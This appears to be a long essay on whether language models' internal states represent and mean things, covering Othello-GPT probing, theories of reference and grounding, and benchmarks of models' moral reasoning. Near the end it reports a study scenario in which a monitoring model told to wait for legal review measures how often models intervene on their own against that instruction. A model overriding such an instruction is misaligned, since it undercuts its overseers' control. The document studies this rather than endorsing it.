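Researchers who edit Othello-GPT's hidden states say the model represents the board. In machine learning, "representation" can mean any internal state of a network. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for states that help explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns the three conditions from the first section (that a state carries information, is used and can be wrong) into tests researchers can run.

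### Could the board inside Othello-GPT be wrong?

A successful probe is enough to meet the first condition. To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property but hardly changes the results of probes for other properties. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in a predictable way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If a researcher erases the information that the subject is singular, both figures should move towards 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the edit had damaged something else.

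To test for error, the researcher starts with a mistake the model makes. For example, Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its hidden states mark "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving those states towards "noun" should raise the probability BERT gives to "grammatical".

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board easily passes the test for information. It also does well on the test for use, since Li and colleagues' edits to it changed the predicted moves as expected. Harding warns that an edit based on a probe's gradient, like theirs, may disturb other properties too. In Othello, most such damage would show up in the scoring. If flipping D3 had also disturbed the representation of other discs, the model would have missed legal moves or predicted illegal ones, but such errors were rare.

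The evidence about error is less direct. After an edit, the hidden states no longer match the real game, and the model predicts moves that are illegal in it, as we would expect from a misrepresentation. Harding's test would start from a position where the unedited model predicts an illegal move, perhaps just after a player has passed. If editing the hidden states to match the real board removed the illegal move, that would show that an error in the model's representation of the board had caused it.

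Some accounts don't require that a representation be capable of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this requirement and points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the requirement redundant for its own account of belief.

Harding deliberately sets aside whether a state would have any meaning without people to interpret it. She fixes the task in advance, so her conditions can't settle that question. They also don't require contact with anything beyond the text. A computer generated Othello-GPT's random games, so the model could be right or wrong only about the position that follows from the moves and the rules, not about a physical board. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) identifies five standard positions on what else meaning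 requires.

### Intentions and contact with the world

Bender and Koller's octopus resembles two older thought experiments. In John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. In Stevan Harnad's version, from 1990, a learner who knows no language has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never reaches anything the symbols stand for.

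Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle's and Harnad's arguments have different targets. Searle's argument was about understanding, and he aimed it at both neural networks and systems that manipulate symbols. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning of their own, whether or not the system understood them, and thought combining symbols with neural networks might solve the problem.

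The case for requiring intentions is strongest when we look at what people do with words. In an example from *The Singleton Fallacy*, someone carrying a heavy load looks at you and calls out "door!" Replying "yes, it is" would show that you know what a door is, but not that you know what the speaker wants. In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that literal meaning requires intentions too. On their view, a model's words have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, which it plausibly lacks, and deferring to other speakers can't replace them.

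One reply is that models do have something like intentions. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think large models probably plan implicitly, which includes evaluating the consequences of what they write. *The Singleton Fallacy* replies that if understanding meant recognising intent, a scripted program that books restaurant tables would understand language better than a model that excels at reading comprehension. That is a good reason not to make intent the only measure of understanding, but it doesn't show that words can have meaning without intent.

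### A word's role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill argue that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" refers to no obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't refer to one, yet people understand both. Even "postage stamp" is a problem for this view. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that exist only online. We would recognise each as a stamp, even without having considered it in advance, because somebody pays for it so that a letter will be delivered.

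Conceptual role theory holds that a word's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, as "stamp" relates to payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the equation f = ma, which gives "force" and "mass" meaning by relating them to each other and to acceleration, even though few people can say what force or mass ultimately is. In this theory, reference is one part of a concept's role, and it matters for some concepts and not others.

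A model could learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped that text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. The entailment theorem in the previous section supports their view. On this account, a system that knew that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", along with thousands of similar facts, would know much of what "cat" means, even if it could not pick out a cat.

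On this theory, meaning is a matter of degree. Barenholtz's static word vectors also capture relations between words, so they would have a little meaning. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this. They note that "water" had a meaning before anyone discovered its chemical composition, and that the discovery enriched the concept.

### Structural likeness and Newman's objection

Søgaard argues that relations between a model's internal states can also give those states reference. The state for "dog" can refer to dogs without resembling a dog if the states for many words are arranged much as the things themselves are, so that a simple mapping can line them up.

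Søgaard's main evidence is that researchers have matched word vectors from two languages and extracted a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to each other. But Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result in support of conceptual roles. If English and German speakers have similar concepts, the relations between words in each language could be similar enough to match without anything outside language. Matches between text models and image models are better evidence for Søgaard. He says they show "weak" referential semantics, because they connect words to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

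One objection, which goes back to Max Newman in 1928, is that structure alone is too easy to match. Suppose a model's states for Lisbon, Madrid, Paris and Berlin lie in a row, in the same order as the cities. We could call a spoon "linked" to a candle, the candle to a shoe, and the shoe to the moon, and these objects would form a row too. The same works for any four things, because we can always make up a relation that puts them in order. If structural likeness were enough for reference, the model's state for Lisbon would refer to the spoon as much as to the city.

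Søgaard replies first that the measure of distance between a model's states is fixed in advance, but this limits only the model's side of the match, and the made-up relation is on the world's side. He also argues that a model's match with the world is looser than the exact kind Newman attacked, but looser matches are even easier to find. His best reply is that a world model must consist of interpretable relations, such as distance in space, which excludes "linked".

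That answers the spoon example, but something besides structure now determines which relations count. Søgaard draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who explains representations as internal states with exploitable relations to the world, such as correspondence, that serve some task. Distances between cities could help explain why a model predicts text about train journeys well, while a made-up link between a shoe and the moon could not.

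### Which corner is which?

Even with natural relations, a structure can sometimes match the world in several ways. Othello provides an example. If we give the board a half-turn, black's starting discs on D4 and E5 swap places, and so do white's on D5 and E4. The starting position looks the same, and straight lines stay straight, so every legal game becomes another legal game. Reflecting the board in either long diagonal has the same effect. (A quarter-turn doesn't, because it puts white discs where black ones should be.)

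| Change to the board | Moves E3, D3 become | Corner A1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | E3, D3 | A1 |
| Half-turn | D6, E6 | H8 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from A1 to H8 | C5, C4 | A1 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from A8 to H1 | F4, F5 | H8 |

If players choose among the legal moves at random, all four versions of a game are also equally likely. The transcripts can distinguish A1 and H8 from the other two corners, because the two diagonals hold starting discs of different colours and black moves first. But nothing in the transcripts shows which end of that diagonal is A1. Someone with an unmarked board could therefore lay out the position in Othello-GPT's hidden states in four ways, all consistent with every game in the training data. The probing experiments used one of these layouts because the researchers supplied the labels for the squares.

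This makes no difference to play. The same discs flip and the same side wins in every layout, and two people facing each other across a board already see it half a turn apart. The layout matters only if somebody points to a corner and asks whether it is A1. Even then, the player lacks only 2 bits of information, because there are four possible layouts. Showing the player which square is E3 would settle the position of every other square, but showing them A1 would still leave two layouts.

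The example is also a problem for a version of conceptual role theory that leaves out reference. A1 and H8 have the same role in the game, so under that version their names would have the same meaning, although they are different squares. Piantadosi and Hill avoid this by allowing reference to be part of a role. They also cite evidence that language models can align their internal structure with the real one from a few examples, as we would expect if text left only a small part of reference undetermined.

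### The history of a word

People could settle which corner is A1 by checking how Othello players use the name. Mandelkern and Linzen defend a general version of this idea in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

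Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it is false. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but he still refers to Peano when he uses the name "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen explain this through the name's history, which runs from Luke through other speakers back to Peano. They draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that reference depends partly on facts outside a speaker's mind. In one of Putnam's examples, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still use "elm" to refer to elms, because they belong to a community whose experts can tell them apart.

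In another thought experiment, a distant planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets could have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. This case is harder than the Othello board because the way people use the word could not reveal the difference.

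Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the text a model learns from is more than bare form, because its words already have histories of referring to things. If the model belongs to our language community in the right way, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, but they don't claim to have proved that it belongs. They ask only whether a model's words refer to things, which is a separate question from whether the model itself does.

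Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the argument applies to names and words for natural kinds, such as "water", but not to most of language. The history of "democracy" leads back to a concept, not an object. What "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. Baggio and Murphy also hold that people, not words, refer. Still, they see a practical reason to allow reference in some cases. If "Peano" in a model's output referred to nobody, we could not say that the model had made a false statement about where Peano taught. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, goes further, arguing that a term's history does not generally determine its reference.

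History also makes reference very easy to achieve. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even a program that samples single words from a text could write a "Shakespeare" that refers to Shakespeare, because it copies a word that already refers to him. Søgaard objects that, by this standard, a model that had learned only to put capital letters after full stops would understand language. That objection is serious if reference amounts to understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words can refer.

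### What training selected a state to do

Coelho Mollo and Millière give more weight to a model's internal states. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and focus on referential grounding, which connects a representation to what it represents. For a state to be grounded in this sense, it must carry information about something in the world, even if only through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information helped the system.

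Text can meet the information requirement because its writers live in the world. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to learning about quarks or ancient cities from books. For the selection requirement, they point to the further training that makes chatbots more accurate. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, its success depends on how the world is. They argue more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough. They find this most plausible for models trained on board games, since tracking the board helps these models predict the next move.

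A camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. A model trained on images might still represent only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself change what the model's states represent.

The argument from further training depends on what the training rewards. If people rate answers by whether they believe them, training will favour states that track the raters' beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents that don't correspond to human concepts. Othello-GPT is a mild example, since it represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

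Søgaard objects that two identical models could differ in whether their words refer. Suppose a developer copies a text-only model and trains the copy further, but the copy already does so well that none of its weights change. If only the further training can provide reference, the copy's words refer and the original's don't. That is strange, but any account that bases reference on history will allow something like it. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from.

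### Which accounts can probing test?

About half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the survey and describes computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is ultimately empirical. She argues that researchers should study whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone. How far such studies can settle the question depends on which account of meaning one accepts.

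| What meaning depends on | What probing and interventions could show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Whether a state represents a goal and shapes the output | Whether words need intentions to have meaning |
| Conceptual role | Whether a model relates concepts as people do | Whether such relations are enough |
| Structural likeness | Whether a match exists and the model uses it | Which match counts if several fit |
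| A word's history | Almost nothing | Whether the model belongs to the right community |
| Causal history and function | Whether a state carries information and affects the output | Why training produced that state |

Probing is most useful for testing accounts that base meaning on conceptual roles or structural likeness. Piantadosi and Hill say we can't work out which meanings a model has from its design or training data, only from how its internal states relate to each other, so poor probing results would count against their account. For example, if interventions showed that a model's answers about stamps never depended on its states for payment or delivery, it would be hard to maintain that those relations gave "stamp" its meaning in the model.

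To show that an internal state has the function of carrying certain information, researchers would also have to study training. Ravulapalli and Chadha's steering results are a start, since the direction they decoded affected the model's answers much more late in training than early on. Researchers would still have to show that training kept the state *because* it carried that information, for example by removing the reward for that information and checking whether the state still develops.

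Probing is least informative about meaning if reference depends on a word's history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that, on Kripke's view, reference does not depend on how a network processes a symbol. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. If those trails matched Wikipedia letter for letter, the model could end up identical to one trained on Wikipedia. Probes would then give the same results on both models, even though only the Wikipedia model's words would have the right history.

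### Degrees of understanding

Understanding may come in degrees even if reference does not. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. It distinguishes three levels of understanding, each of which depends on a different kind of internal organisation.

The most basic kind is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Their example is a sparse autoencoder feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses occur only when the bridge appears in the input, so it isn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical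 form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The next level up is understanding the state of the world, which connects concepts into particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes. The highest level is principled understanding, in which a compact mechanism replaces many separate facts. Some small networks appear to memorise their training examples for a long time, then suddenly begin to solve new ones. Their internal complexity usually falls at the same point, which suggests that they have replaced stored examples with something closer to a rule.

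Othello-GPT fits the middle level well, because its record of the board changes with each move and affects its predictions. The case that it has principled understanding is weaker, since it relies largely on local rules of thumb. CodeLlama fits the middle level less well than Othello-GPT, since it seems to work out a box's contents only when asked.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model that reaches a higher level still keeps the mechanisms below it. It can apply a general principle to one problem and a shallow association to the next, or use both on the same problem. They therefore prefer to ask which mechanism produces a particular answer, rather than whether language models as a class understand. This mixture also affects how far people can trust a model, because a correct answer from a shallow association does not guarantee that the model will get a similar question right.

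## Is moral meaning harder to learn from text than other meaning?

Researchers can check an Othello probe against the true board, but a moral probe only against what people say. Relying on agreement between people also removes disputed cases. Liga and colleagues, for example, dropped nine of the 89 moral pairs they gave to raters because the ratings fell short of the study's standard.

Suppose annotators label 100 acts as right or wrong and are mistaken about ten of them, as many people in slave-owning societies were about slavery. A probe that perfectly tracked right and wrong would score 90%, so researchers would think it was worse than one that perfectly tracked the annotators' opinions and scored 100%. Popular belief causes a similar problem for truth probes, but researchers can add true statements that few people believe, whereas there is no agreed list of right acts that nearly everyone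 condemns.

A successful moral probe therefore shows that a model tracks moral opinion. Unless morality is just opinion, we need a further argument to show that the model tracks what is right. This makes moral meaning harder to check than the meaning of "coconut", but not necessarily harder to learn.

### Learning from verdicts

Delphi was a prominent attempt to teach a model morality from text. *Can machines learn morality?* (2021) describes it as a system that predicts people's ethical judgments about everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a bear to save your child as okay, but exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong.

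Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that such a system can at best mimic the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. Delphi learned from pairs of a situation s and a judgment j. Training of this kind typically minimises

−Σ log p(j | s),

where p(j | s) is the probability the model gives to the judgment. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators say that stealing medicine for a dying child is wrong and 30 say it is okay. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of p, its loss on these answers is −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.7. A perfectly trained model reproduces the poll, and the result would be the same if the 30 had much better arguments.

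The people polled were crowd workers, and where the datasets gave demographic information, most identified as white and American. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found that Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles of its annotators' demographic groups.

Talat and colleagues also found that the data mixed moral judgments with other kinds of judgment. Delphi's output was "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant, although the first is a religious rule and the second is health advice. The word "should" makes these kinds of judgment easy to confuse. Whether you should do your homework may depend on what you want, what you are trying to achieve or what the rules require, and it is often unclear from the text which is meant.

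Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is that ethics is a continuing debate in which people revise norms by dissenting from them, so an average of existing opinions can't replace it. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a system's verdicts on new cases amount to instructions about what to do.

The argument about polling applies less directly to a general language model. Delphi's moral training consisted of short judgments, while a language model also learns from court rulings, sermons and arguments between strangers, in which people defend their verdicts and sometimes withdraw them. Still, its basic training rewards predicting what people write, and nothing in that objective directly favors the better argument over the more common one.

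### Does a moral judgment have to move anyone?

Some philosophers, called motivational internalists, hold that a sincere moral judgment involves some motivation to act on it. Suppose someone says that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal and no disapproval of thieves. In the 1950s, the philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such a person may be using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean roughly "what other people call wrong". If internalists are right and a language model has no such motivation, then it uses moral words only in this inverted-commas sense, even when its verdicts are good.

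Externalists, such as David Brink, reply that we can imagine an amoralist, someone who understands that an act is wrong but doesn't care. If amoralists are possible, then a model could also mean what it says about morality without being motivated by it. Philosophers were debating this about people, without resolving it, long before anyone applied the debate to language models.

Even if moral words express attitudes, their meaning must include something more. Peter Geach pointed out in the 1960s that people also use these words in sentences that condemn nothing, such as "If stealing is wrong, then paying someone to steal is wrong." A person can accept that sentence without disapproving of theft, so part of the meaning of "wrong" must lie in the inferences it supports, which a model could learn from text.

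*The moral psychology of obligation* (Tomasello, 2019) describes the sense of obligation as a distinctly human motivation with a demanding force. Experiments could show whether something in a model plays part of this role. Zou and colleagues made a start with text adventure games, in which changing the models' hidden states had a small effect on how immorally they played. Such experiments can show that an internal state guides choices, but not that the model feels any demand.

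### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment to moral words. They were arguing against the view that "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word, much as "water" refers to H₂O because that is what people have been calling "water".

Suppose people's use of "right" depends on the consequences of acts on Earth, but on duties, such as the duty to respect property, on Moral Twin Earth. People on both planets use the word to give advice, to praise and blame, and to decide what to do. A traveller from Earth says that stealing medicine for a dying child is right, and someone on Moral Twin Earth says it isn't.

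If one person used "water" for H₂O and another used it for XYZ, they would have nothing left to argue about once they learned the chemistry. If "right" worked the same way, the argument about the medicine would also be a misunderstanding, because each speaker would be correct about a different property. Horgan and Timmons think the argument would instead strike us as a real disagreement about what is right. They conclude that the property that regulates a community's use of a moral word does not determine what the word refers to.

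This makes it harder to extend Mandelkern and Linzen's argument from names to moral words. A model may inherit the reference of "Peano" from the people whose text it learned from, but if Horgan and Timmons are right, "wrong" does not get its reference in that way. That would also be true when people use the word, so the thought experiment gives no special reason to doubt what a model means by it.

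The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment may even support the view that models can learn moral meaning from text. The role of the Twin Earth word in advice, blame and decisions seems to make it a translation of "right", and people do much of their advising and blaming in writing. Janice Dowell has also questioned the thought experiment itself, arguing that being competent in English doesn't make us reliable judges of what words mean in an imaginary community's language.

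### How much of morality happens in words

Morality might be easier to learn from text than other kinds of meaning because of how people use language. *On the moral functions of language* (Li and Tomasello, 2021) argues that people use language to start, maintain, revise and coordinate moral norms. A Duke University dissertation, *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, proposes that language and morality both evolved where people had to collaborate to survive.

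Moral words seem to differ from words like "coconut" in that some of the acts they refer to can take place in writing. An apology in an email is a real apology, and people also make promises, accuse each other, offer excuses and forgive each other by email. Bender and Koller's octopus never encounters a coconut, but if A promises B something by message and breaks the promise, the octopus intercepts the promise, B's complaint and A's excuse. It still doesn't observe what A did or failed to do on the island.

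Text also records reasons. Someone who writes "You shouldn't have read her diary, because she trusted you" gives a verdict and a fact that supports it. A model could learn from many such sentences that trust matters in other cases too. Delphi's short judgments contain far fewer reasons.

People use moral words competently without agreeing on what they refer to. A utilitarian, a believer in divine commands and someone who thinks there are no moral facts can all follow an argument about whether a lie was justified. It would be unreasonable to require a model to settle a question that competent speakers haven't settled. This shared competence fits best with conceptual role theory, according to which much of the meaning of "wrong" lies in how it relates to harm, blame, excuses and punishment.

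Children seem to learn some moral meaning through conversation. *Children's everyday moral conversation speaks to the emergence of obligation* (Bartsch, 2020) reports that patterns in children's moral talk fit Tomasello's account of how obligation develops. But other people also blame children, forgive them and hold them to their promises, whereas a base model only processes records of this happening to others.

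On balance, how moral words work in inferences seems easier to learn from text than what a coconut looks like. Their connection to motivation may be impossible to learn that way, if it is part of their meaning at all.

### Stealing medicine for a dying child

What a model would have to represent about this theft depends on what "wrong" means.

| What "wrong" means | What the model would have to represent | Experiment that could detect it |
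|---|---|---|
| What people condemn | How opinion on the theft divides | Compare the model's hidden states with surveys of groups that disagree |
| A role in moral reasoning | How the child's need and the owner's loss bear on the verdict | Change one of these facts in the hidden states and see whether the verdict shifts as predicted |
| An attitude that moves the speaker | A state that drives both verdicts and choices | Erase the state behind the verdict while the model acts as an agent |
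| A role in guiding conduct, whatever the local standard | How "wrong" relates to blame, apology and refusal | Train models on text from communities with different standards and compare their states for "wrong" |
| A fact independent of opinion | Whether the theft really is wrong | None, without an independent way to find out |

The second row is the easiest to test with existing methods. The verdict should be harsher if the pharmacist had already offered the medicine for free, or if the stolen dose was meant for another dying child, but it should not depend on the colour of the thief's coat. A researcher could run the model on the original story and on the version with the second child, then copy the hidden states that encode the difference from the second run into the first. If the verdict became harsher and the model's account of everything else stayed the same, the model would be using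 that fact as a reason.

Liga and colleagues already use some phrases that differ only in the purpose or reason at the end. They also found that models often give more weight to harm to others than to the same harm to oneself, which is some evidence that the models' verdicts depend on a morally relevant difference. But none of this would show that the models give each reason the weight it deserves.

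### Tests of moral competence

A model can give an acceptable moral verdict for bad reasons or for no reason. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). They warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not test moral reasoning adequately.

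In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral competence into five tasks: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment and noticing what information is missing. About 590 people compared answers from six models with answers from ordinary people, without judging whether any verdict was correct. On 12 published stories, no model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and several models' answers did better.

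The researchers then used 12 new stories with irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. Three models now did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. The score of the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, implies that its answer would be preferred to the human one about 41% of the time. The comparison was demanding because the human answers were the best of several for each story. Professional philosophers did no better than other people, so the ratings may not have measured skill in moral reasoning.

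Later results are mixed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), eight newer models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 stories, with and without distractions such as unrelated chat histories. The two lists for the same story had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated stories.

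These findings are compatible, because distraction could change how a model weighs considerations without changing which ones it lists. Kilov and colleagues also point out that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. A model that gave the same generic list for every story would appear perfectly stable.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,000 moral dilemmas with philosophers' lists of what a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark underestimates models because it scores free-form answers against those lists. They had three leading models write their own lists, which covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points. The models' free-form answers covered 68 to 72%.

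That is good evidence that the models know which considerations are relevant. But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% with its list, nearly matching the leading models, and only 54% in its answers. We therefore can't learn much from the list-writing task about what separates good moral reasoning from poor.

### Four conditions that need no right answer

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose a test that mostly avoids the problem of who decides what is right. They check whether a model's choices follow a coherent policy at all, using four conditions:

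- Stability requires the model to choose the same way when only the wording changes.
- Monotonicity requires its choices to move in one direction, or not at all, as one morally relevant quantity increases.
- Decisiveness requires it not to choose like a coin flip when the same prompt is repeated.
- Pareto viability requires it to take an option that everyone affected prefers and every authority permits.

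In one scenario, a model monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has been instructed to wait for legal review. The potential harm rises in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Suppose a model intervenes in 10, 20, 60, 90 and 100% of runs at the five steps. Monotonicity is the net change in this rate divided by its total movement. Both are 90 points, so the score is 1. If the rates were 10, 50, 30, 90 and 100%, the total movement would be 130 points and the score about 0.69, before a correction for random noise.

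Decisiveness is

D = 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p),

where p is the rate at each step. It is 1 if the model always makes the same choice at a given step and 0 if it always splits evenly. The first set of rates gives 0.54, because the model is undecided in the middle.

None of the nine models met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Rewording a scenario changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the change was more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Monotonicity was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, so as the stakes rose, choices usually moved in one direction or stayed about the same. Doing well in one scenario did not predict doing well in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score was 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for a scenario about disclosing a bank's data policy.

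The test can detect incoherence, but a high score doesn't show that a model is competent. A simple program that waited unless it had explicit permission to act could get a perfect score on the leak scenario. Several models did well there by consistently going along with an engineer who asked them to intervene, however much harm was at stake. Three scenarios are also too few to support general conclusions about a model.

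Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability. A model may have a stable moral policy that superficial wording interferes with, or it may have no policy beyond its responses to particular wordings. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations, but probing could help, and Libert and colleagues suggest connecting each kind of failure to a model's internals. If the hidden states represented the stakes and permissions in the same way across all five wordings while the choice changed, the model would have a stable grasp of the situation but fail to act on it. If that representation also changed with the wording, the failure would start with how the model represents the case.
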